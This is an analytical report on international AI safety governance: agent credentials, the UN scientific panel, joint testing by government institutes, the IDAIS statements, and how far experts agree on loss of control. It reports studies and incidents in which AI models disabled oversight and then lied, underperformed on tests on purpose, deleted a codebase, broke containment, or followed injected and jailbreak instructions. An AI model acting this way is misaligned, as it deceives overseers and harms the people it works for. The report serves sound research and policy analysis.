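The agent's developer has to build the check that runs before each action, the cloud provider has to supply the closed environment, and the furniture maker has to decide which steps need approval. The furniture maker's task is easy to neglect. Huawei's cloud business warns users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

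Least privilege would not stop every attack. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction to accept an inflated price, and the agent might obey, because accepting invoices is its job. If the agent had used the accountant's login, the bank's records would show that she made the payment.

Traceable identity prevents this confusion. The agent has its own identifier and a digital credential, which might authorize it to prepare transfers of up to €5,000 on the accountant's behalf until the end of the day. The bank can verify the credential and refuse a larger transfer. If the agent hands the price check to a second agent, the records include the handover. The company can then trace the bad payment to the second agent and withdraw that agent's credential without shutting down the rest. The cloud provider ties each credential to a particular environment, so a thief who copied it could not use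 it elsewhere.

Some problems remain unsolved. The accountant may leave the company while an agent is still working on her authority, and the companion report only advises companies to have a policy for this. Some agents exist too briefly for permanent credentials to make sense. The bank also has to recognise the credential, which requires a common standard. Some popular agents already ignore the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors.

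### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel has a much longer political history than the Singapore meetings. States promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 after negotiations between governments (Onmanorama, 2026). *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years.

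The panel's members come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government, so the two Americans do not represent the US government.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and finished its report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*, it came out on 1 July to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of UN member states held in Geneva five days later. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

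### What the panel found

The report covers seven domains. On AI science, the panel found that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Tests can no longer measure this progress adequately, partly because models get nearly everything right on many of them.

In health, education, science and agriculture, the panel found the best results where AI did a narrow job within a system that already worked. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and thousands kept their sight because clinics could treat them afterwards. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutor that gave only hints raised them by 127%. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot later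 did worse than expected on a test.

The economic findings are mostly about uncertainty. Forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with collapsing wages. Among American workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other work, while Danish studies found almost no effect. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but age may explain part of the difference, since the American figure covers only young workers and the Danish studies cover all ages.

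The panel reported that attackers could trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. It also found that AI's energy and water use was growing and that nobody measured it consistently from manufacture to disposal.

The human rights and democracy domain deals largely with persuasion. Additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and its false claims are as persuasive as its true ones. The panel also discusses the annulment of Romania's presidential election, but notes that social media's role is disputed.

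A group of mostly Western writers might have missed the findings on culture, autonomy and children. Current models work well in only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages they handle poorly than in English, so a safeguard that passes its tests in English may fail in other languages.

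The panel counted over 40 kinds of governance rules, standards and voluntary commitments, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. It described the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs.

The report shows signs of its short preparation time. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the main text gives the year as 1940 and applies the figure only to the United States. A United Nations press release quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, calling some of the findings "independently verified", although the panel reviewed existing research without repeating any of the studies.

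### Three documents with different jobs

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | None from other governments; Singapore convenes the scientists | UN General Assembly |
| Scope | Capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Technical safety research, and practices for managing agents | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
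| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | Over 100 contributors, with a small writing team | 40 appointed members |
| Role of governments | Nominate experts who comment; Britain runs the secretariat | Singapore helps to write; other officials contribute | The Assembly appoints the members; Germany, Japan and Spain help to pay |
| What it leaves out | Policy recommendations, bias, privacy, copyright, the environment | AI policy, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars | Military AI |

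The UN panel has by far the strongest mandate, but even there, governments approved only the panel's members, not the text of its report. The panel had full discretion over the content, and no government has accepted any of its findings. The report expresses the members' "broad consensus", and a disclaimer adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

When the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in February, one justification was that the UN panel could take over the broader concerns. The panel's first report covers most of them, with substantial treatment of bias, privacy, the environment and the concentration of AI in a few companies. But it mentions copyright only in passing, as a legal uncertainty, so neither general report now reviews copyright.

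Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it applies this rule less strictly. It says "the most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the design of persuasive systems and not just the content they produce. It also describes a platform at the UN as a promising place for developers, states and scientists to talk, which amounts to a UN body recommending a bigger role for the UN.

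### Whether a universal mandate costs precision

Loss of control is a good test because both general reports assess it and experts disagree about it. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for situations where control is hard or impossible to regain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in February that current systems lack the capabilities to cause this. The report's 2025 edition described how widely expert opinion varies.

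The UN panel does not define the term. It warns that as systems gain autonomy, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that existing oversight cannot manage this risk. Losing control of one agent can be a much smaller event than the loss of control described in the International AI Safety Report. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. The company lost control of the agent for a time but regained it without trouble. A minister who reads the UN report cannot tell which kind of event the panel means, whether today's systems could cause the more serious kind, or how much experts disagree about it.

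The Singapore Consensus is more precise about loss of control than the UN report. It repeats the judgement that current capabilities are insufficient, then lists abilities that researchers can measure separately, such as a system's ability to copy itself to another computer or resist a shutdown. It states that such experiments do not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

Limited time and space probably explain the UN panel's vagueness better than its universal mandate does. The panel had three months to cover seven domains, and its report has 58 pages with references, against 220 for the International AI Safety Report. Under the same mandate, the panel was very exact about cyberattacks. It reported that an advanced model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that the best models' success rate at reproducing known software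 flaws had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. It also recorded disagreement about jobs and growth in some detail.

The mandate does, however, have one clear limit. The General Assembly restricted the panel to the non-military domain, so on biological and chemical weapons it can assess criminals and terrorists but not state weapons programmes. States with such programmes are unlikely to have agreed to a broader mandate.

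The panel could be more exact about loss of control in its later publications. Its first full annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Before then it plans to publish shorter briefs. The subjects it has named include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not loss of control.

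## Joint testing by government institutes and talks between Chinese and Western scientists

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report review existing research, while two other channels produce new work. Government institutes test AI models together and compare their methods, and a group of senior Chinese and Western scientists signs joint recommendations to governments and developers. The institutes' network has no Chinese member. The scientists represent no government, although some work for organizations with close ties to one.

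### The network and its new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some take part through an AI safety institute and others through another government office.

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to a UK government press release from the following week, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. Two leading members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became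 the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST.

The United States founded the network under Joe Biden and stayed in it under Donald Trump. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting around the time the United States seems to have dropped its backing for the International AI Safety Report. The report's American panel member had come from the Department of Commerce, which also oversees NIST.

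Ten days after the report came out, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explained why the agency still took part. The agency wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Safety is not on that list, but the agency could pursue all three aims by helping to write the tests.

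### Three joint tests

The network had run three joint tests by July 2025.

| Exercise | Leaders | Subject | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | A trial run on one model | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Safeguards in ten languages | Not among the participants |
| July 2025 | Singapore and United Kingdom | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Not among the participants |

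*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the first exercise as a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025), published on the day the Paris summit opened, gives the date of the second exercise.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise in detail. The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). They translated these into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model judged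 whether each answer was acceptable, and human speakers of each language checked its judgements.

The safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, for which developers have plenty of training data. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. The share of acceptable answers was above 80% for one model but only above 60% for the other, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the language. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions.

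Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model did better, and they treat the results as less important than the lessons about method. Their figures come from a single run per language, with few people checking the answers. The models were also far from the frontier when the full account appeared in January 2026. A government could learn from this exercise how to test safeguards in Telugu, but not whether any product on the market is cause for concern.

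Some of the lessons about method came from differences between testers. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether that affected the results. People's judgments also varied, with some changing their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes had to discuss what "safe" meant, and they added a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither label, such as gibberish.

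The third exercise tested agents, which is harder because agents take actions as well as answer questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. Many came from tests for chatbots, so the institutes changed questions such as "how can I do this" into orders to do it. They gave the agents tools that only simulated actions, so that no agent could send anyone a real payment or password, which made the tests safer but less realistic.

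Much of the work was defining what counted as a pass. Suppose a user asks an agent to publish some posts saved in a file, and one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks the user what to do. It fails if it publishes everything. It also fails if it refuses the whole job, because the request was harmless. If the user asks for something criminal, the agent passes only if it refuses. Without such definitions, one institute might count a refusal as safe and another as a failure, and they would score the same agent differently.

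Drawing on lessons from the second exercise, the institutes used two AI judges instead of one and recorded more about the quality of each answer. France and South Korea also ran their own variations, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Britain led the separate cyber strand, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

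### Why testers can agree when governments don't

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that the members agreed on in San Diego. These include practices that few scientists in any field would object to: testers should state what a test is for, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, give the uncertainty of their results and consider different languages and cultures.

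The network's first full guidance, completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, is more useful. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of what a model can do. One of its main points is that testers who compare models should always score answers in the same way, but how they obtain those answers should depend on what they want to learn. They must keep the instruction constant to learn how two models respond to it, but may need to write a different one for each model to learn the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look incapable.

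For example, a British and a Korean tester might give the same model the same chemistry questions and get scores of 40% and 60%. If both record their instructions, settings and number of attempts, they may find that the Korean tester spent longer improving the prompts. They can then agree that the model can score 60%, even if governments would respond to that score differently. Britain might ask the developer for more safeguards, while the United States might consider the model ready for export.

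The guidance avoids that disagreement because it does not cover how to interpret results. This is the main reason members can agree on measurement while disagreeing about policy. Members can also want the same test for different reasons, with Britain seeking to encourage adoption and NIST seeking to spread American methods. The guidance repeatedly builds on a NIST draft, so American methods have been spreading as Washington wanted.

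The guidance leaves out much of what matters for severe risks, including agents, attempts to break safeguards, experiments on how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The members had some reason to begin with simpler tests, since new testing organisations are likely to run those first. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

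Some of the omitted subjects would also be harder to agree on. In San Diego, the members had not agreed on whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, or on how much testers should disclose. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as weapons data and methods for breaking safeguards, but those exceptions cover the tests that governments would most want to compare.

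### Washington and the British tests

Britain's institute depends on American companies for early access to the most capable models. In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop providing it. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, that the Americans should go first "because they're American companies."

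According to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Politico reported that the companies raised no objection and that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kommersant adds that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. But political pressure may not be the only reason for the restriction. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

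On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped its request. Reuters repeated the report the next day but got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the two companies (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Reuters took the change as a sign of a softer line on international safety work. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

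The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but that can be long enough for testers to miss the period before a release, when they can still persuade a developer to fix something. A request from the White House was enough to cause it, and at least one company complied. The same thing could happen again, since reversing the request gives Britain no right of access to the next model.

Britain and the United States had no dispute about how to test models. Both belonged to the network, which had finished its guidance only two months earlier. But the guidance is of little use to an institute that has no model to test. The network's language exercise avoided this problem by using open-weight models, which any institute can download without asking the US government. Technical cooperation therefore needs less political permission for models that are already public than for new, closed ones, the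 kind Britain set up its institute to examine.

### The Shanghai statement

Chinese scientists have a different channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University started it in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Participants meet for a few days and sign a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines", such as a ban on developing AI that can copy itself without human approval or deceive its creators. In Venice that September they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to prepare together for emergencies.

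The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, also signed. Nobody signed as an American official, but the signatories include Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the research body under the industry ministry.

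The signatories believed that some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. Earlier statements had mostly treated this as a future danger. Bengio signed the statement, but the Key Update he published three months later was more cautious about what such behaviour meant outside the laboratory. This may be partly because a review, unlike an appeal, has to present the evidence on both sides.

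They made three requests:

- Governments should require developers to test advanced models rigorously before release and monitor them before and after it.
- States should agree on red lines for what AI must never do, in a form that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on later additions.

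The mandate of the International AI Safety Report would have barred the first two requests.

The scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The consultancy's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. The official summaries of Hinton's meetings contain general remarks about balancing development with safety but mention no specific risk. IDAIS describes no comparable meetings with American officials.

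China's government showed more interest in AI safety that week, but there is little sign that the statement caused this. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans should always control AI, and his main messages were close to those of his 2024 speech. The conference released an action plan that proposed mutually recognised safety tests between countries and sharing information about threats. These proposals fit the scientists' requests, but the organisers issued the plan in the conference's name and identified no government body to carry it out.

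In a less noticed development, an official of the state planning agency publicly confirmed for the first time that the government had backed the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association. This coalition of institutions presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, had suggested that the government probably backed it mainly because China wanted to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth was the leadership's more immediate priority. A body created mainly to join those discussions could still be a useful partner for foreign testers.

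### The London statement

The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with a more immediate danger. The participants expected people outside government, even those with minimal capacity, to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They thought biological misuse would follow more slowly. All four founders signed the dialogue's statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

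Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full signed text in Chinese and English. The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They wanted a "legal compact" for this rather than voluntary promises, and considered delays especially important for open-weight models. They also asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks, and called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They said that until defences improve, developers should give only vetted users access to the most dangerous biological capabilities.

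The signatories said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. This request is easier to accept because of the threat it addresses. Both governments could be victims of a criminal group using an AI model, and neither has to discuss its own hacking of the other. The Shanghai statement was more demanding because rules on systems that escape control would restrict what each country's developers may build.

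By April 2027 it should be clearer whether the London statement's forecast about cyberattacks was right, which makes the statement riskier for its signatories than a warning without a date. Neither of the Tsinghua accounts, published five to seven weeks after the meeting, mentions a response from the Chinese or US government.

The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese version also defines "non-state actors" as those acting without a government's authorisation, a condition missing from the English definition. The numbers are rhetorical and the recommendations are largely the same, but in a treaty the difference in definitions could decide whether the rules cover a hacking group with official approval.

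### What tests and signatures can establish

When published studies disagree about a model, a literature review often can't establish whether the model or the method caused the disagreement. In a joint test, institutes can give the same model the same tasks and change one part of the method at a time until they find the cause. But they may also share a mistake. If ten institutes follow the same guidance, a model that recognises tests could mislead all of them, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

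The signatures on the Shanghai list show that Wei Kai, a manager in a Chinese ministry's research body, and an employee of a leading American company were willing to support verifiable red lines in public. Wei Kai probably would not have signed something his superiors strongly opposed, so his signature suggests that Beijing at least tolerates the statement. It doesn't show that his superiors would accept an inspection. The organisers also bring together people who already take extreme risks seriously, so the participants are more likely to agree with each other than AI scientists in general.

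The scientists' most ambitious request, a red line against AI that deceives its developers, can be verified only if testers can measure whether a model tends to do so, and the network's guidance does not yet cover such tests. China and the United States would also both have to trust the results. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua research centre, proposes that Chinese and American scientists work out together which capabilities to test and how to check them without exposing a model's parameters or trade secrets. Dong adds that verification cannot remove all the politics, since someone still has to set the red lines and choose the test data. The network would be an obvious place for this joint work, but China is not a member, and an invitation is unlikely while NIST takes part in order to counter authoritarian influence.

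## How far the agreement among experts is real

Scientists from rival countries kept testing models, drafting reports and signing statements together after the Paris summit. Their documents describe AI's risks in similar terms, which could mean experts came to share an understanding of those risks. The similarity could also mean that a small group wrote much of the text, or that the contributors left out whatever they disagreed about.

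Loss of control is the clearest example of disagreement among experts. Computer Weekly reported that the interim edition of May 2024 already recorded differing opinions on its likelihood. In the full edition of January 2025, Bengio called its probability "particularly contested".

### One risk in six documents

In January 2025 the experts agreed that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but they held three different views on whether one would occur in the next several years, ranging from implausible to likely. Bengio explained that AI probably would not gain the necessary abilities in that time unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out.

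Some of the evidence in that edition was mathematical. In simplified models, most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bengio also reported the objections that some of these models falsely assume a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way, and that nobody can directly observe "goals" in today's general-purpose models. There was little experimental evidence. Testers commissioned by OpenAI to examine its o1 model found only basic abilities to evade oversight.

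A few months later, the *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) quoted Bengio's summary of the three views word for word to show that experts lacked a consensus.

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave no estimate of the likelihood and relied on the few laboratory studies of models that misled their testers.

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but no longer attributed this to a consensus of experts. They dropped the phrase about "the next several years" and no longer mentioned a separate group who thought loss of control likely, leaving only people who found it implausible and people who thought it likely enough to deserve attention because of its severity. They also made the definition stricter. In 2025 loss of control meant having no clear path to regaining control, while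 the 2026 main text requires that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible.

The February edition reported more experiments. One model, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what it had done. Other models scored lower on capability tests when told that a high score would restrict their release. But when models tried such things, they usually failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. They also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

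In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of agents breaking them was accumulating. The revised Singapore Consensus, published the same month, repeated that current capabilities were insufficient for a loss of control, but called highly autonomous systems "an imminent concern" and reported fears that some could spread online like an invasive species. Its section on assessing the risk no longer includes the 2025 version's passage on the lack of consensus.

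| Document | Likelihood | Evidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Impossible for existing systems; no agreed estimate for later | Mathematical models and early tests | Three views, from implausible to likely |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | As in the January report | Some systems tried to avoid replacement in tests | States that experts lack a consensus |
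| First Key Update, October 2025 | No estimate | A few laboratory studies of models misleading testers | Uncertainty about real use; no account of expert opinion |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Impossible for existing systems; no estimate for later | More laboratory studies; models regularly recognise tests | Two views: implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention |
| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | No estimate; no guarantee that agents will obey | Growing number of agents breaking instructions | None recorded on this risk |
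| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Insufficient capabilities so far; autonomous agents an imminent concern | Tests of separate abilities, such as resisting shutdown | 2025 passage removed |

The evidence changed because models improved and researchers ran more experiments on them. It is less clear why the recorded disagreement shrank, since the writers never reported that anyone had changed their mind. The stricter definition may explain some of it, because fewer people will call an outcome likely if it has to be nearly irreversible. The rest may be due to editing. Comparing the two Singapore texts establishes only that the writers removed a paragraph, not that the experts settled their differences.

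Statements about likelihood are also easy to misread. In Le Poidevin's summary for Reuters, the UN panel warned that there is no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That sounds far more alarming than the February judgement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, but both can be true. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and an expert who puts it at one in two can agree that there is no guarantee against it.

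### How many people worked on more than one document

The February 2026 report lists 92 authors, including Bengio and the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Eleven of them (12%) are also among the roughly 120 people named in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, where they make up about 9% of the names. The overlap was almost the same a year earlier, when 12 of the 96 contributors to the January 2025 report were also on the first Singapore list.

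An overlap of 12% is too small to support the charge that the same people wrote both documents. But those people hold many of the positions that matter most for the wording:

- Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior advisers to it. All four sit on Singapore's 14-member steering committee.
- Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, who worked on the report as a writer and an adviser to the chair, are two of Singapore's three lead writers.
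- Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, and Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, two of its three chapter leads, contributed in Singapore.
- Kwan Yee Ng, another of the report's writers, helped to coordinate the Singapore text, and Denise Wong, a panel member, contributed to it.

Four of the six people who led the report, including Bengio, also took part in Singapore. The four on the steering committee founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they are not a random sample of experts.

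The UN panel's membership is more separate. Only four of its 40 members helped write the February report: Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, also served on the report's advisory panel. Bengio is the only person on all three lists. He chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and helps steer the Singapore text.

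The documents therefore shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. The Singapore contributors cite the International AI Safety Report as their source for the claim that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control. Their agreement is still worth something, because more than a hundred people who had no part in the report read that claim or had the chance to, but few of them would have rechecked the evidence.

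### What the contributors did not have to agree on

Bengio's team could also make agreement easier by leaving subjects out. People argue about some of the subjects that the February report dropped, such as bias and copyright, partly because they want different things. Bengio wrote in 2025, for example, that fairness has no universally agreed definition. Writers who disagree about whether AI companies should pay for the books they train on can still work together on a report that never mentions copyright.

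This objection is weaker than it looks, because the same change left the report with the subjects that scientists understand least. These include loss of control, the most contested subject. If Bengio had wanted an easy consensus, he could have kept privacy and dropped loss of control.

Within the section on loss of control, however, the 2026 edition narrowed the subject. The 2025 edition discussed "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems and gradually stop checking them. In 2026 this became a footnote that points to the section on human autonomy. Passive loss of control does not require AI systems to resist human control, so some people who doubt the more dramatic scenarios might have taken it seriously. The Singapore texts kept it, and their 2026 version discusses AI systems gradually gaining economic and political influence. Scientists who use the term "loss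 of control" in these documents may therefore be referring to different dangers.

The writers also made their vocabulary more neutral. The 2025 table of capabilities that could undermine control included "scheming". The 2026 table replaced this with "oversight evasion", which describes what a system does without suggesting that it has plans. A sceptic can accept this description of an experiment more easily, but still doubt that the experiment is strong evidence about future systems.

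The larger problem is that contributors mostly agreed that the risk deserves attention, which is much weaker than agreeing on how large it is. An expert who puts the chance of a loss of control within ten years at 0.1% and one who puts it at 30% can both sign a sentence saying that the risk deserves attention because the outcome could be severe.

They will probably disagree as soon as a government proposes a rule. Suppose the rule costs $1 billion and halves the risk of $1 trillion in damage. It prevents an expected loss of $500 million by the first expert's estimate, which is less than it costs, and $150 billion by the second's. A regulator who knows only that both experts want the risk taken seriously can't tell whether they would support the rule.

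Bengio and colleagues acknowledged part of this difficulty when they listed, as a gap in the evidence, the question of how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are justified. Experts have agreed more easily on research all along. According to Computer Weekly, the contributors to the 2024 interim report disagreed about how dangerous the technology was, but broadly agreed that governments should prioritize understanding it better.

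### The sceptics who took part

The best reply to these doubts is that people who disagree with Bengio contributed to the report. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to both full editions, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor helped write both. Together they have argued that AI is best understood as a "normal technology", whose effects will spread over decades and which people can control by fairly ordinary means. Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence, also advised on both editions.

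Their participation gave informed critics a chance to object to weak evidence, which seems to have improved the text. The 2025 edition pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, so losing control of some software need not be a catastrophe. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave the sceptics' two main arguments, that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They traced the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where companies and governments will use it.

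That is more useful than saying only that opinions differ, because new evidence can bear on each point. For example, if agents can soon work unsupervised for weeks, the sceptics' first argument becomes weaker, but the argument about monitoring may still hold.

Still, Narayanan's name on the report does not mean that he agrees with all of it. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any particular contributor's views. Neither he nor Kapoor is on either Singapore list or on the UN panel, so this reply is much stronger for the International AI Safety Report than for the other documents. The Singapore contributors may well include other sceptics, but they removed the passage on disagreement, so their text shows little sign of scepticism.

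### Evidence that does not depend on the authors

Incidents are better evidence than any list of names because they happen whether or not a committee expects them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The news came after the UN panel's report and five months after the International AI Safety Report, so neither group of authors could have chosen the incident to fit its argument.

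The breach weakens one of the sceptics' objections, that models do such things only in experiments designed to provoke them. The breach alone is not a loss of control in the report's sense, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A sceptic could also see the breach as an ordinary security failure and conclude that companies need better containment.

The incident makes the February judgement about "current systems" look dated. Bengio and colleagues based it on observations that models showed only crude ways of undermining oversight, could not work alone for long, and could not reliably keep themselves running or copy themselves. That edition's chart of self-copying skills covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old when it came out. By November, METR's 50% time horizon for public models was about twelve times the report's figure. None of this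 proves that the judgement is now wrong, but repeating it about the models of December 2026 would require new tests.

### What experts outside the process think

Surveys can record views that a jointly written text leaves out, because each person answers separately. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030. According to Axios, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. The International AI Safety Report contains no such estimates, and numbers this high would probably surprise many of its readers.

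The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the researchers defined a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. A single severe hurricane can cost that much. An expert could expect a cyberattack or a market crash on that scale and still consider human extinction absurd. The survey therefore supports the view that experts take large-scale harm seriously, but it does not settle the dispute over the most extreme outcomes.

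The separate estimates are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Few experts would put the chance that high by 2030. The risks overlap, since the same event could count under several of them, which lowers the total. People also tend to give higher probabilities when they consider dangers one at a time, so the individual estimates may be too high.

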